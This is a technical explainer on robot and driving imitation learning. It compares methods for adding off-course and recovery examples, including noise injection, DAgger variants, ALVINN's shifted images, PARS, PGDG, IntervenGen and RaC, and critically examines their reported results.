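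A policy can agree with the expert everywhere outside that radius but output a small nonzero action at the origin. It can fit every noisy recording exactly, yet when it runs undisturbed, it reaches the origin and then steps away from it. The smoothness condition limits the size of this wrong action but still allows it to be proportional to σᵤ², so the trajectory error is at least a constant times σᵤ⁴. More noisy runs do not reliably remove this error, but a single clean run reveals it. Similarly, in the earlier example, training only at offsets of ±1.4 left the gain near the centre uncertain.

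The mixture also changes how much noise a developer should use. For noisy runs alone, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound that is the sum of two terms, one proportional to E_demo/σᵤ² and the other to σᵤ². Stronger noise shrinks the first term but increases the second. If all constants equal 1 and E_demo is 0.0001, the bound is smallest at σᵤ = 0.1, where it equals 0.02. A more accurate learner has a smaller E_demo, so the best noise level would be even lower. Adding clean runs removes the σᵤ² term, so with the same E_demo and σᵤ = 0.5 the bound falls to 0.0004. The developer can then make the noise as strong as the smoothness of the system permits.

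However, the noise that suits this theorem does not take the expert to the boundary of the recoverable set. In the one-variable system, noise of up to 0.1 keeps the offset below 0.143, less than a tenth of the way to the boundary at 1.5. The data contains hundreds of small corrections but no recoveries that need full steering. Such data is rare in ordinary operation and can prevent compounding error, but a policy trained on it still has to extrapolate if a strong disturbance takes it close to failure.

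### Tests on simulated bodies, and the comparison with DART

Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated human body that can fall over. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each recorded run lasted up to 300 steps. For each combination of settings, they trained five policies and scored them on 100 new runs.

On HalfCheetah, with half of the runs clean, they tried noise sizes of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Performance improved with stronger noise, and with enough noise, a single round of data collection did about as well as methods that use several. This agrees with the theorem for mixed data rather than the older advice to keep the noise tiny. At a noise size of 0.5, they also varied the share of clean runs from none to all. A mixture helped, but the exact share made little difference once the data contained enough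 noisy runs. So the gap around the undisturbed path, though possible in theory, caused little trouble here.

Humanoid allows less noise because a strong disturbance makes the expert itself fall, which ends the run. Zhang and colleagues tried noise sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. They chose the upper limit so that the shortened runs still contained 80% of the steps of full-length runs. Some of the strongly disturbed runs therefore ended in falls, and their last steps probably include states from which no action could have kept the body upright.

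They compared noise injection with DAgger and with DART, an earlier form of noise injection that Laskey and colleagues published in 2017. In DART, the developer trains a policy after a round of demonstrations, measures how its actions differ from the expert's, and shapes the noise for the next round to match those differences. If the policy errs mostly in steering, the expert's steering receives most of the noise. The expert still drives throughout, but the developer has to alternate between collecting data and training.

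Zhang and colleagues divided the same total number of runs into five equal rounds for DAgger and DART. Plain noise matched both on HalfCheetah. It did better on Humanoid at some data sizes, which they attribute to poor runs by DAgger's early policies and to DART's overly aggressive shaping of the noise. Plain noise has an advantage here because it does not depend on how good an unfinished policy is. The comparison covers only two simulated bodies, and the Humanoid plot has no error bars, so it does not establish that shaping the noise is useless in general. Equal noise in every motor could be a poor choice for a robot with one delicate motor and several sturdy ones. Zhang and colleagues also caution that plain noise may not suit highly dexterous tasks.

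The expert networks in these tests also differ from people because they respond to each disturbance at the next step, so their intended actions always fit the current state. A human driver takes a few tenths of a second to react, so the log would pair some corrections with later states than the ones the driver was reacting to. Both tests scored policies only on ordinary runs, so they measured how well noisy training data protects a policy from its own errors, but not whether it helps when the ground becomes slippery or someone pushes the robot.

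### A test with an expert that has memory

In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested noise injection in a wider study of action chunking. A policy's execution horizon is the number of actions it carries out before it observes again. Many robot policies do best at an intermediate horizon, which is puzzling because a robot that observes more often can correct its mistakes sooner. One explanation is that frequent decisions give errors more chances to compound. If so, noisy demonstrations should help most at short horizons and make frequent observation the better choice.

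Zeng and colleagues favour a different explanation, based on memory. Human operators pause, count attempts and remember plans, whereas most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera images. A single image does not show how long the robot has already waited, so a policy that copies a ten-step pause may wait indefinitely. Executing a long sequence of actions without using new images takes the robot past the pause.

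Zeng and colleagues tested noise in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top. The expert was a program with human-like habits, such as waiting a hidden number of steps between stages. They scaled the noise to the precision each stage required, tried five noise sizes and varied the share of clean runs from 60% to 90%. Moderate noise raised the success rate at a horizon of one action and at horizons of eight or more, but badly chosen settings lowered it. Noise did not clearly shift the best horizon towards shorter values.

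They do not regard this as a clean test of the compounding-error explanation, because the expert's memory interfered with the method. Once the expert program had moved on to a new stage, it stayed there even if the noise pushed the arm back to where the previous stage would normally apply. The data could therefore contain different actions for nearly the same image, which favours long horizons. The recorded sequences created the opposite bias. Each later action in a sequence responded to noise that the log left out, so the sequence did not show what the expert would do undisturbed. This mismatch hurts long horizons more, because the robot carries out more of those later actions.

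The result is therefore consistent with Theorem 2, which assumes an expert that reacts only to the current state. Human operators rarely meet that assumption, which is a problem in practice. When the same study used demonstrations from a program without hidden memory, the best horizon was four actions with 100 demonstrations and close to one with 200 or more. Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding error has a large effect when data is scarce and a modest one when there is more. By this reasoning, noise injection should also help most with small datasets.

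### A second person as the disturbance

A person can disturb a run in ways that motor noise cannot, for example by moving the object the robot is about to grasp. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested an early version of this idea in simulation. Each of 25 participants spent about ten minutes trying to pull an object out of a robot's grip, and the robot earned less reward if it lost its grip. After training, the robot picked up a bottle and held it against a random pull in 40% of tests, compared with 4% for a robot that had trained alone. For a half-nut, the rate was 36% with either kind of training. Duan and colleagues suggest that the method helps most with objects that have few secure grasps. Overall, training against people did not work significantly better than training against a simulated adversary. However, the participants disturbed the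 learner rather than an expert, and nobody demonstrated the right response.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Collection*, disturbed the demonstrator instead. One person controls a robot remotely while a second person, the adversarial operator, interferes in three ways:

- When the gripper comes within 15 centimetres of an object, the adversarial operator shifts or turns the object, so the demonstrator has to find a new grasp.
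- The adversarial operator moves the container after the robot has begun to carry the object towards it.
- The instruction changes partway through the run, for example from one destination plate to another.

The recording continues throughout, so one run can contain several approaches to the same object. Some disturbances also make the demonstrator fail and try again, which adds examples of recovery that a smooth demonstration would not contain. The trained robot sometimes did the same, reopening an empty gripper and reaching for the fruit again.

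Huang and colleagues collected 80 disturbed runs and 120 conventional runs of a robot picking up a piece of fruit and placing it on a plate. The disturbed runs lasted longer, so the two sets contained similar numbers of camera frames, 96,000 and 90,000. The team fine-tuned the same pretrained vision-language-action model, π0, on each set. At the highest of three table heights, close to the limit of the robot's reach, the policy trained on disturbed runs had an average success rate of 0.72, compared with 0.13 for the policy trained on conventional runs.

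Each average combines six rates from ten trials each, so the gap is 43 successes in 60 compared with 8 in 60, which is too large to be due to chance alone. The individual rates are much less certain. Five successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. At the standard height, the same policy scored 1.0 for both picking and placing in the main results, but 0.9 for picking and 0.875 for placing in a later comparison.

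More seriously, the datasets differed in more than disturbance. Only the adversarial set included varied table heights, which gave the policy trained on it an advantage in the test at the greatest height. The conventional demonstrations also kept the fruit near the middle of the table, while the disturbances moved it across the whole work area. Half of the test trials placed the fruit in varied positions, and the conventional policy failed all of these at every height.

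The results for each condition show how much this matters:

| Table height | Fruit position | Conventional data | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Near the centre | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Standard | Varied | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Greatest | Near the centre | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Greatest | Varied | 0.00 | 0.77 |

Each rate averages three tasks: picking up fruit, placing it, and placing a kiwi, which neither training set included. In the one condition that both sets covered well, the difference was two trials out of 30. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that varied training data is better than uniform data, but little evidence that the variety has to come from disturbing a run in progress. A third dataset, with undisturbed runs from varied positions and heights, would show whether the disturbances themselves help.

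Huang and colleagues also moved the fruit or the plate during the test runs, which is a more direct test of robustness. The policy trained on disturbed data succeeded in 88% of these trials at the standard height, down from 100% when nothing moved. The conventional policy scored zero, but these trials again used varied positions, where it had already failed without any disturbance. The comparison therefore does not show how a policy trained on equally varied but undisturbed data would have performed.

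The claim that a fifth of the adversarial data beats the full conventional set has the same weakness. The policy trained on adversarial data averaged 0.65 and the conventional one 0.24, but tests with disturbances, where the conventional policy scored zero, made up half the weight of each average. With stationary objects, both policies picked up the fruit at a rate of 0.5, although the one trained on adversarial data placed it more successfully, at 0.75 compared with 0.45.

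Comparing the two sets by frame count also understates the human time this method takes. Collection and labelling took about 46 milliseconds per frame for the adversarial set and 47 for the conventional one, but these figures count the two operators as one. If both work for the whole session, the adversarial set takes about 7,600 seconds of human time and the conventional set 4,200. Huang and colleagues reply that the second operator needs less skill and intervenes only occasionally.

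In an earlier trial, a different robot had to pick up a transparent cup. They used the method with ACT, a smaller model trained from scratch on that single task. They report better robustness overall but give no success rates, because the hardware was unreliable. When the cup's height varied, the gripper moved back and forth instead of closing on the handle. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging depth and to the model being too small to learn inconsistent actions across so many different situations.

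Zeng and colleagues' work suggests another possible cause. After the adversarial operator moves an object, the demonstrator's next action may depend on a plan that the current image does not show, so two similar images can have conflicting labels. In their experiments, policies given only two frames also switched back and forth between actions that each looked reasonable. If the same thing happened with the cup, a larger model would not be enough, and the policy would need a longer history of frames as input.

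## Building off-course examples from existing recordings

Noise injection and adversarial operators both need an expert at the controls while the disturbance happens. A developer who already has recordings of smooth runs can instead compute off-course examples from them, usually by shifting a recorded state by a chosen amount, working out an action that would lead back from it, and adding the new pair to the training set. This takes computer time rather than driving time, and nobody has to steer off course deliberately. However, no expert ever acted in the shifted state, so the label's accuracy depends on the rule used to compute it.

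### Computing the way back for a car

Suppose a recording shows a car in the middle of its lane on a straight road. The developer shifts the camera image so that the car appears to be y = 0.5 metres too far to the right, still parallel to the lane. The label should be a steering command that brings the car back to its line at a point L = 20 metres ahead. Over that distance, a car on an arc of constant curvature κ moves sideways by about κL²/2. Setting this equal to y gives

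κ = 2y/L² = 2 × 0.5 / 20² = 0.0025 per metre

This is a gentle left turn with a radius of 400 metres.

If the car followed the whole arc, it would reach the line at an angle of about 3 degrees and cross it. In use, though, the policy issues a new command with every image, and the point it aims at keeps moving ahead. If it has learned the rule for wrong headings as well as wrong positions, the offset after x metres is approximately

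0.5 · e^(−x/L) · (cos(x/L) + sin(x/L))

The car is still 0.25 metres off its line after 20 metres. It overshoots by 2 centimetres at about 63 metres and then settles. A policy that responded only to the sideways offset would keep swinging from half a metre on one side to half a metre on the other and back every 89 metres. Examples with shifted positions alone do not rule out such a policy, so the developer also needs examples with rotated headings.

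### ALVINN

The method goes back to ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes the first version, which learned from simulated pictures of roads. Generating 1,200 of them took about six hours, and the network became unreliable if a real bend was sharper than the simulated ones.

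Pomerleau then switched to behaviour cloning and trained the network while a person drove. In 1990, he pointed out in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the driver stayed so close to the middle of the road that the network saw no examples of recovery.

In a later chapter, *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau explains why he considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose but rejected it. Someone would have had to switch learning off while the van left its line and on again while it returned, or the network would also have learned to swerve off the road. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different settings, which takes time and is dangerous in traffic.

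Instead, software made 14 additional images from every camera frame. In one version, Pomerleau used random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and rotations of up to 6 degrees. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (March 1991) describes another version, which shifted each image seven times to either side in steps of 0.25 metres. Each frame and its 14 variants replaced 15 older examples in a store of 200, so a long straight stretch could not erase what the network had learned about bends. After a person had driven for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour. Separate networks learned to drive on a dirt road, a cycle path and a two-lane highway.

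Pomerleau calculated the labels with the exact form of the curvature rule. If the car would miss the target point by a distance d when driven straight ahead for L metres, the radius of the arc is (L² + d²)/2d, or 400.25 metres in the example above. The developer has to choose L, and Pomerleau found that the distance travelled in two to three seconds gave stable control. Twenty metres therefore suits a car travelling at 7 to 10 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, a two-second lookahead is 40 metres, and the radius for the same half-metre offset would be about 1,600 metres.

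People also vary in how sharply they correct. In a study that Pomerleau cites, drivers at 50 kilometres per hour corrected a one-metre displacement with turning radii from 511 to 1,194 metres. The formula matches the sharpest of these responses, 511 metres, with a lookahead of 2.3 seconds. On an open road many labels would work, so small errors in the rule matter little.

The shifted images caused more trouble than the labels. To create one, the program treated the ground as flat, calculated which point on the ground each new pixel would show, and copied that point's brightness from the original image. Part of the shifted view always lay outside the original image. At first, the program filled this gap with the nearest visible point, which smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear closely tracked the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it and drove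 poorly on real images, which have no smear.

To fix this, Pomerleau extended lines and road edges in the direction of travel, as they would normally continue. On 100 real images, this reduced the network's average steering error from 3.5 to 2.2 output units, on a scale of 30 units from sharp left to sharp right. The test compared the network's steering with a person's on images from that person's driving. It therefore shows that the artefact damaged ordinary steering, but it does not measure how well either network recovered from a real deviation.

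### Side cameras and altered trajectories

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA recorded real off-centre images with two extra cameras, one on each side of the central camera. They labelled these images with steering that would return the car to its line within two seconds. They warped images to simulate other shifts, and rotations, by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground. This distorts objects that stand up from the road, such as poles and other cars.

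*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the driverless-car company Waymo, avoided this problem by giving the policy a top-down drawing of the road and surrounding traffic instead of camera images. A program can redraw this view from any position without missing pixels. The researchers displaced the car midway through a recorded stretch and fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the displaced point, to the original end. The second half of the path then showed a return to the lane.

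Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. Bansal and colleagues added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so that the policy could use these examples without simply copying the altered path. They report that imitating 30 million recorded examples was not enough for complex driving, and that ablation tests in simulation, which removed parts of the method, supported using both the perturbations and the extra penalties.

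Redrawing the scene does not change what the other road users do. If the car is shifted half a metre closer to a cyclist, a real cyclist might brake or move over, but the recorded one keeps to the original path. The best action might also be to slow down rather than steer back, which the curvature rule does not account for.

### Recovery labels for robot arms

If a robot arm's policy uses action chunking, the developer can specify where the arm should end up after a deviation without specifying how it gets there. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, September 2026) presents such a method, called Perturbation-Augmented Recovery Supervision (PARS).

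An older technique, noise augmentation, adds noise to the robot's joint readings but keeps the recorded actions as labels. Suppose a joint moves from 30 to 50 degrees in 20 equal steps, and the developer changes the starting reading to 32 degrees. If the actions are joint displacements, as in Park and Lee's experiments, the labels are still 20 moves of one degree. The policy learns to repeat the same motion from 32 degrees, so the joint ends at 52 degrees instead of 50.

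PARS leaves the first ten steps after the shifted reading unlabelled and requires the last ten to match the recorded joint positions, here 41 to 50 degrees. The policy therefore has to remove the two-degree error by the eleventh step, in whatever way it likes. The full training loss is

error on all 20 recorded actions + λ × error on the last 10 positions after the shift

where the first term uses the unperturbed reading and λ sets the weight of the recovery examples. Diffusion and flow-matching policies, which generate a sequence by gradually transforming random noise, need a complete sequence as their target. For most of these, the current policy generates a sequence from the shifted reading, and the program adjusts it until its second half comes closer to the demonstration. The adjusted sequence then serves as the label.

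Park and Lee tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated robot-arm tasks from the RLBench collection. Each policy learned a task from 100 demonstrations and then attempted it 50 times. It predicted 20 actions at a time and carried out all of them before observing again. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Policy | No perturbation | Noise augmentation | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0 | 60.0 | 66.9 |
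| Streaming flow | 49.8 | 46.7 | 61.6 |
| Transformer | 57.4 | 59.3 | 67.7 |
| ACT | 58.8 | 60.0 | 68.2 |
| Diffusion | 47.6 | 46.2 | 56.0 |
| Diffusion with filtering (KDPE) | 53.5 | 56.7 | 60.2 |

PARS raised the average by 7 to 12 percentage points, while noise augmentation changed it by between −3 and +3. The true gain may be smaller, because Park and Lee report PARS with the best perturbation setting for each task. If they chose the setting on the same 50 trials, some of the gain is luck. At a true success rate of 60%, a result from 50 trials has a standard error of 7 points, so the best of three equally good settings would score about 6 points above its true rate on average.

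A separate measurement supports the claim that the policies learned to recover. Park and Lee took off-course states that the ordinary policies had reached and measured the distance between each predicted sequence and the demonstrated joint positions. With PARS, four of the six policies ended closer to the demonstrations than they began. The two diffusion policies still moved away, but much less than they did without PARS.

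The method perturbs only the arm and gripper readings and leaves the rest of the observation as recorded. This is realistic while the arm moves through empty space. But if the gripper is holding a cup, displacing the arm would also move the cup, so the altered example describes a situation that cannot occur. Camera images would create a similar conflict because they would still show the arm in its old position. Park and Lee gave their policies numerical positions instead of images and did no tests on physical robots.

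### When contact makes the computed action wrong

A robot that is touching something may be unable to return to the demonstrated path in a straight line. If a plug rests against the rim of its socket, moving it directly towards the recorded position presses it into the rim. In *MILES*, Papagiannis and Johns (2024) measured how much this matters by having a robot physically try out its own corrections. After one human demonstration, the robot moved to random poses within about 4 centimetres and 4 degrees of the recorded path and tried to return in a straight line. Its arm was compliant, so it could slide around an obstacle, and the program recorded the path it actually took. The program discarded returns that missed their target, and stopped collecting data if a camera image showed that the robot had disturbed the scene.

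In an ablation, Papagiannis and Johns kept the same observations but replaced the recorded actions with computed moves towards the nearest point of the demonstration. Average success over seven tasks fell from 87% to 73%. Success fell most for inserting a power cable, from 85% to 20%, and a USB stick, from 70% to 40%. It did not change for twisting a screw, putting bread in a toaster or opening a lid, and it rose from 85% to 95% for plugging into a socket. With 20 trials per task, only the cable result is clearly too large to be chance, but it shows that a geometric label can be badly wrong in a task that depends on contact.

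A physics simulator can test corrections without wearing out a robot. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, introduced such a method, PGDG, in May 2026 for two-armed tasks such as turning over a large cardboard box. It expands a single human demonstration in five stages:

1. Move the object to a new starting position and shift the recorded hand motion with it.
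2. Randomly alter the motion plan many times, run each version to the end in the simulator and discard the failures.
3. Score the successful runs by how much time they spend at a useful distance from the demonstration, and remove near-duplicates.
4. Concentrate the random alterations around the plans that remain, and repeat from stage 2.
5. At the states furthest from the demonstration, search for a better short sequence of actions, checking that the rest of the run still succeeds.

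The useful distance lies between two limits, r_min and r_max. The program finds the largest deviation in each successful run and sets the limits at a low and a high quantile of these values. If d is the distance from the demonstration at a given step, the step scores

1 − max(0, r_min − d) − max(0, d − r_max)

and the run's score is the average over its steps. A run therefore loses points both for staying too close to the demonstration and for straying too far.

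The outer limit is only a rough guide to the edge of the recoverable set. A successful run proves that the simulated system could recover from every state along it, but a failed run does not prove that recovery was impossible, since a different plan might have worked. Distance also does not account for the direction of an error, and Dai and colleagues found that errors in a few joints mattered far more than errors in the others.

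Policies trained on PGDG data succeeded in 78% to 97% of simulated trials on the four tasks. Policies trained on data that varied only the object's position, generated in the style of an earlier program called MimicGen, succeeded in 38% to 70%. On a physical robot, success at pitching the box over rose from 35% to 82% in 40 trials. Without the filter for near-duplicates, success fell on every task, and generating more runs did not reliably help.

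The main cause of failure on the physical robot was unexpected slipping. Real cardboard deforms at the surface and edges, while the simulated box was rigid, so grips that held in simulation sometimes failed on the real box. The simulator removes corrections that violate its physics, but its errors in modeling friction and stiffness carry over into the labels. PGDG also searches only near the original demonstration, so it is unlikely to find a completely different way to recover the box.

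### Starting from the policy's own mistakes

In all these methods, the developer decides which deviations to create. ALVINN's shifted images covered positions and headings but not skids, and PARS perturbs every joint by random amounts that may not resemble the errors a policy makes. An earlier system, *IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024), instead runs the learned policy to find where it goes wrong and then constructs a recovery from there. The system was designed for robots that misjudge where an object is.

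The researchers first trained a policy with accurate object positions, then gave it wrong ones and had a person take over when it made a mistake. After ten interventions, they automated data collection in simulation. For each new example, the program moved the object, gave the policy a new false position and let it act until a contact revealed the error. It then shifted one of the human recoveries to fit the object's true position and replayed it. If the task succeeded, the recovery was added to the training set without the mistaken actions that preceded it.

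Hoque and colleagues expanded the ten interventions to 1,000 and tested the resulting policies 50 times per task, again with wrong object positions. They also generated 1,000 examples that reused the ten original mistakes, to check whether new mistakes mattered.

| Data added to the original training set | Fitting a nut on a peg | Two-piece assembly | Loading a coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 6% | 2% |
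| 10 human interventions | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 synthetic, original mistakes | 86% | 52% | 42% |
| 1,000 synthetic, new mistakes | 98% | 70% | 80% |

Letting the policy make new mistakes added 12 to 38 percentage points, which is good evidence that the choice of deviations matters as well as the number of examples. The conditions were favourable, however. As a stand-in for a sense of touch, the robot received the object's true position as soon as it made contact. With only partial information on contact, success fell to 90% for the nut and 66% for the assembly. Constructing the recoveries also required the true positions, and the tasks involved slow movements and rigid objects, for which shifting a recorded motion is most likely to work.

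Synthetic interventions were less effective than the same number of human ones. In the assembly task, 100 synthetic interventions gave a success rate of 24%, compared with 46% for 100 human interventions. The synthetic data did better only in larger quantities, reaching 70% with 1,000 interventions and 88% with 5,000. All the synthetic interventions came from ten human ones, which took 3.6 minutes to collect, while collecting 100 human interventions took 29.9 minutes.

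## Human takeovers and demonstrations of recovery

In IntervenGen's assembly task, human rescues were more useful than the same number of synthetic ones. To collect human rescues, a developer runs an unfinished policy, waits for it to go wrong and has a person show what it should have done. The person can label the correct action while the policy keeps running, take over and finish the task, or move the robot out of trouble before finishing it. This choice affects the cost of the data and what a policy can learn from it.

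### DAgger round by round

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the on-policy data that the linear error bound requires. It has one setting, β, the probability that the expert and not the policy controls a given step. The developer takes these steps:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy, letting the expert act with probability β at each step.
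3. Ask the expert for the right action in every state of the run, whoever was in control.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, usually with a smaller β, and finally keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the simplest version, β is zero after the first round, so the expert only labels. Ross and colleagues tested this version on a racing game whose track floats in space. A simple linear controller steered the kart from images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning did not improve however many laps the human expert recorded, because the laps were nearly identical. After five rounds, the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

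DAgger's second test, on a version of Super Mario Bros., shows why β, the expert's share of control, can be useful. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the policy trained to copy it had no examples of what to do when Mario was pressed against one, and he often stayed stuck there. DAgger collected expert labels for these positions, but its early runs also filled the dataset with near-copies of the same stuck position. When the expert kept some control, with β halved each round, Mario got free and the data became more varied. The average distance rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,250 long.

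A single bad run can be very informative in the one-variable system from earlier, x′ = 1.2x + u. Suppose a clone with a gain of zero starts at an offset of 0.01. The offset takes 20 values below one third, and the expert's labels for these are enough to estimate the gain with a standard error of about 0.05. The same precision took 10,000 samples when the states stayed close to the centre. However, if nobody stops the run, the system soon leaves the recoverable set, which on a physical machine could mean a crash.

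### Why people label badly without control

A driver judges a turn of the wheel by how the car responds. With β at zero, turning the wheel has no effect, so the driver doesn't get this feedback. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that labels collected this way are likely to be poor.

DAgger shares control at random between the human driver and the learned policy. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the probability that the human controlled a given step (β) started at 0.85 and fell by 15% per round, reaching 0.44 in the fifth. At that level, control switches on about half of all steps. This feels to the driver like a delay in the steering, and people respond to such delays by changing how they drive. Kelly and colleagues compare it to aviation, where a pilot's overcorrections can make an aircraft oscillate. Switching between two controllers can also make a system unstable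 even if each is stable alone.

Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) lets a human expert take full control for as long as they want. The policy drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's driving goes into the dataset, and the developer retrains the policy after each round.

Kelly and colleagues compared the three methods on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. All three started from a policy cloned from 10,000 examples and could use 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect the labels were getting worse, but they did not measure label quality separately.

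Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, driving roughly a kilometre with each. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger did neither. This is far too little data to rank the two interactive methods, and they present the result only as a reason for further tests.

### When to take over

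The timing of a takeover determines which edge data the developer gets. In the one-variable system, suppose the policy applies no correction and the operator notices the problem at an offset of 1.0. If the operator takes over immediately, full correction brings the offset below one third in five steps. After a two-step delay, the offset is 1.44 and recovery takes 17 steps. After three steps it is 1.73, which is outside the recoverable set, so an operator who delays to record the longest possible recovery is one step away from making recovery impossible.

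Taking over early is safer, but the operator may interrupt deviations that the policy would have corrected itself, and the recordings then contain few near-failure states. The operator's sense of danger also may not match the boundary of the recoverable set. A nervous driver may take over long before the car reaches that boundary, while one who cannot see that the road is icy may take over too late.

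Kelly and colleagues state that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly. Even in their slow weaving test, a safety driver sat in the car while a second person used a separate wheel and pedals to give demonstrations. A fast drone would leave less time for a takeover, and a robot hand can damage a part before the operator sees that it is pressing too hard.

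### Letting the robot ask for help

HG-DAgger requires someone to watch the robot continuously, which is impractical if one person supervises a whole fleet. Kelly and colleagues had already found that disagreement among several copies of a policy could indicate danger. They set a threshold from the disagreement logged when humans took over. In simulation, runs that started below this threshold had about one twelfth as many collisions per metre as runs that started above it.

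Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, used a similar signal to let the robot request help itself. Their program calls a person if either of two estimates is too high:

- Novelty is the variance among the actions proposed by several policies, each trained on a different random sample of the data. A high variance suggests that the state is rare in the training set.
- Risk is 1 − Q, where Q is a learned estimate of the probability that the current policy will complete the task, discounted so that distant success counts for less.

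The novelty test and the risk estimate correspond roughly to two of the senses of "edge" in the opening section. Moving a spoon towards someone's mouth may be familiar from the data but leaves little room for error, so a novelty test alone would miss it. However, the risk estimate describes what the current policy can do, not what the best possible policy could do, so a high value does not mean that a state is near the boundary of the recoverable set.

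The developer sets the thresholds by choosing a budget for requests. If the budget is 1% of steps, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the values in states the policy has already visited. Since either test can trigger a request, requests could reach almost 2% of steps. The robot regains control only when its action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below the median.

This stricter condition produces fewer but longer takeovers. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the operator as C × (L + I), where C is the number of takeovers, L is the delay from switching control, and I is the number of human actions per takeover. If L is 20 steps, ten takeovers of 10 actions each give a burden of 300 steps, while two takeovers of 50 actions each supply the same 100 actions with a burden of 140 steps.

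In a study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the participants' performance on their own task by 58%. The study suggests that well-timed requests for help are useful, but it does not address what the person should demonstrate after taking over.

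### Recover first, then correct

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RaC* that an operator who takes over a robot gives a more useful demonstration by backing up and trying again than by continuing from wherever the robot has ended up. Operators often try to continue. For example, when a robot is putting a shirt on a hanger and the tip has missed the collar, the operator may work the tip in from its awkward position instead of pulling the hanger back and starting the insertion again.

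A recovery segment is a retreat that ends in a state like those successful demonstrations passed through earlier in the task. A correction segment moves the task forward, ending in a state like those that come later. Retreating is usually easier to learn than correcting, because the hanger can be in many suitable places before an insertion but in very few after one. It also returns the policy to states that its existing data already covers.

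RaC requires every takeover to contain a recovery segment followed by a correction segment, and the run ends as soon as the correction is complete. If the run continued, the policy would begin the next step of the task from a state the operator had created, which might differ from the states the policy reaches by itself.

Training uses the original complete demonstrations, the recovery and correction segments, and any run the policy completes without help. The program discards the policy's actions from every run in which a person intervened, including the stretch that led to the mistake. A later section covers ways to learn from these stretches.

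To make takeovers easy, Hu and colleagues used a virtual-reality controller with a side button. Pressing the button gives the operator control of the arms from their current position, and releasing it returns control to the policy. A heat map on the overhead camera image shows where the grippers were most often in the first demonstrations, so the operator can see which regions the policy's training data covers well.

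Operators need the first rule. In a simulated assembly task, takeovers without it contained three to ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery, compared with one to two when operators followed it. Recoveries are even rarer in ordinary demonstrations. Hu and colleagues examined 1% of DROID, a widely used collection of robot-arm recordings, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes and a correction in 16.58%.

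### What a retry is worth

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and r the chance that the robot recovers after a failed attempt. With up to three attempts, the chance of completing one step of a task is

p + (1 − p)rp + ((1 − p)r)²p

If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p = 0.6, and the robot recovers from a failed attempt with probability r = 0.9, it completes the step within three attempts with probability 0.6 + 0.216 + 0.078 = 0.894. It then completes a task with five such steps 57% of the time, compared with 8% if it gets only one attempt at each step, even though the policy's success rate per attempt is the same.

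Each further retry adds less than the one before. Hu and colleagues write that the chance of never succeeding falls exponentially with the number of retries, but this holds only if every recovery works. If recovery works 90% of the time (r = 0.9), some failures are final, so the policy completes a step only 93.75% of the time even with unlimited attempts.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A robot that misjudges the position of a collar may well misjudge it again. Suppose p is 0.9 in half of all situations and 0.3 in the other half, and stays the same through all three attempts. The average for a first attempt is still 0.6, but three attempts now complete a step only 80% of the time, and all five steps are completed only 32% of the time. Retries add nothing if the cause of the first failure also makes every later attempt fail.

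### How strong the evidence for RaC is

On shirt hanging, the RaC policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a closely matched task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate took 89 hours, assuming one minute each. The 95% confidence interval for the RaC result runs from 66% to 87%, so the two success rates are indistinguishable, but RaC used far less data.

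That comparison suggests a large saving, but it is not controlled, so the exact factor is unreliable. The two teams used different robots and different policies, and the older policy also trained on 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task, which are not counted in the 89 hours. RaC's total excludes runs that the policy completed unaided, although someone had to watch them in case it needed help.

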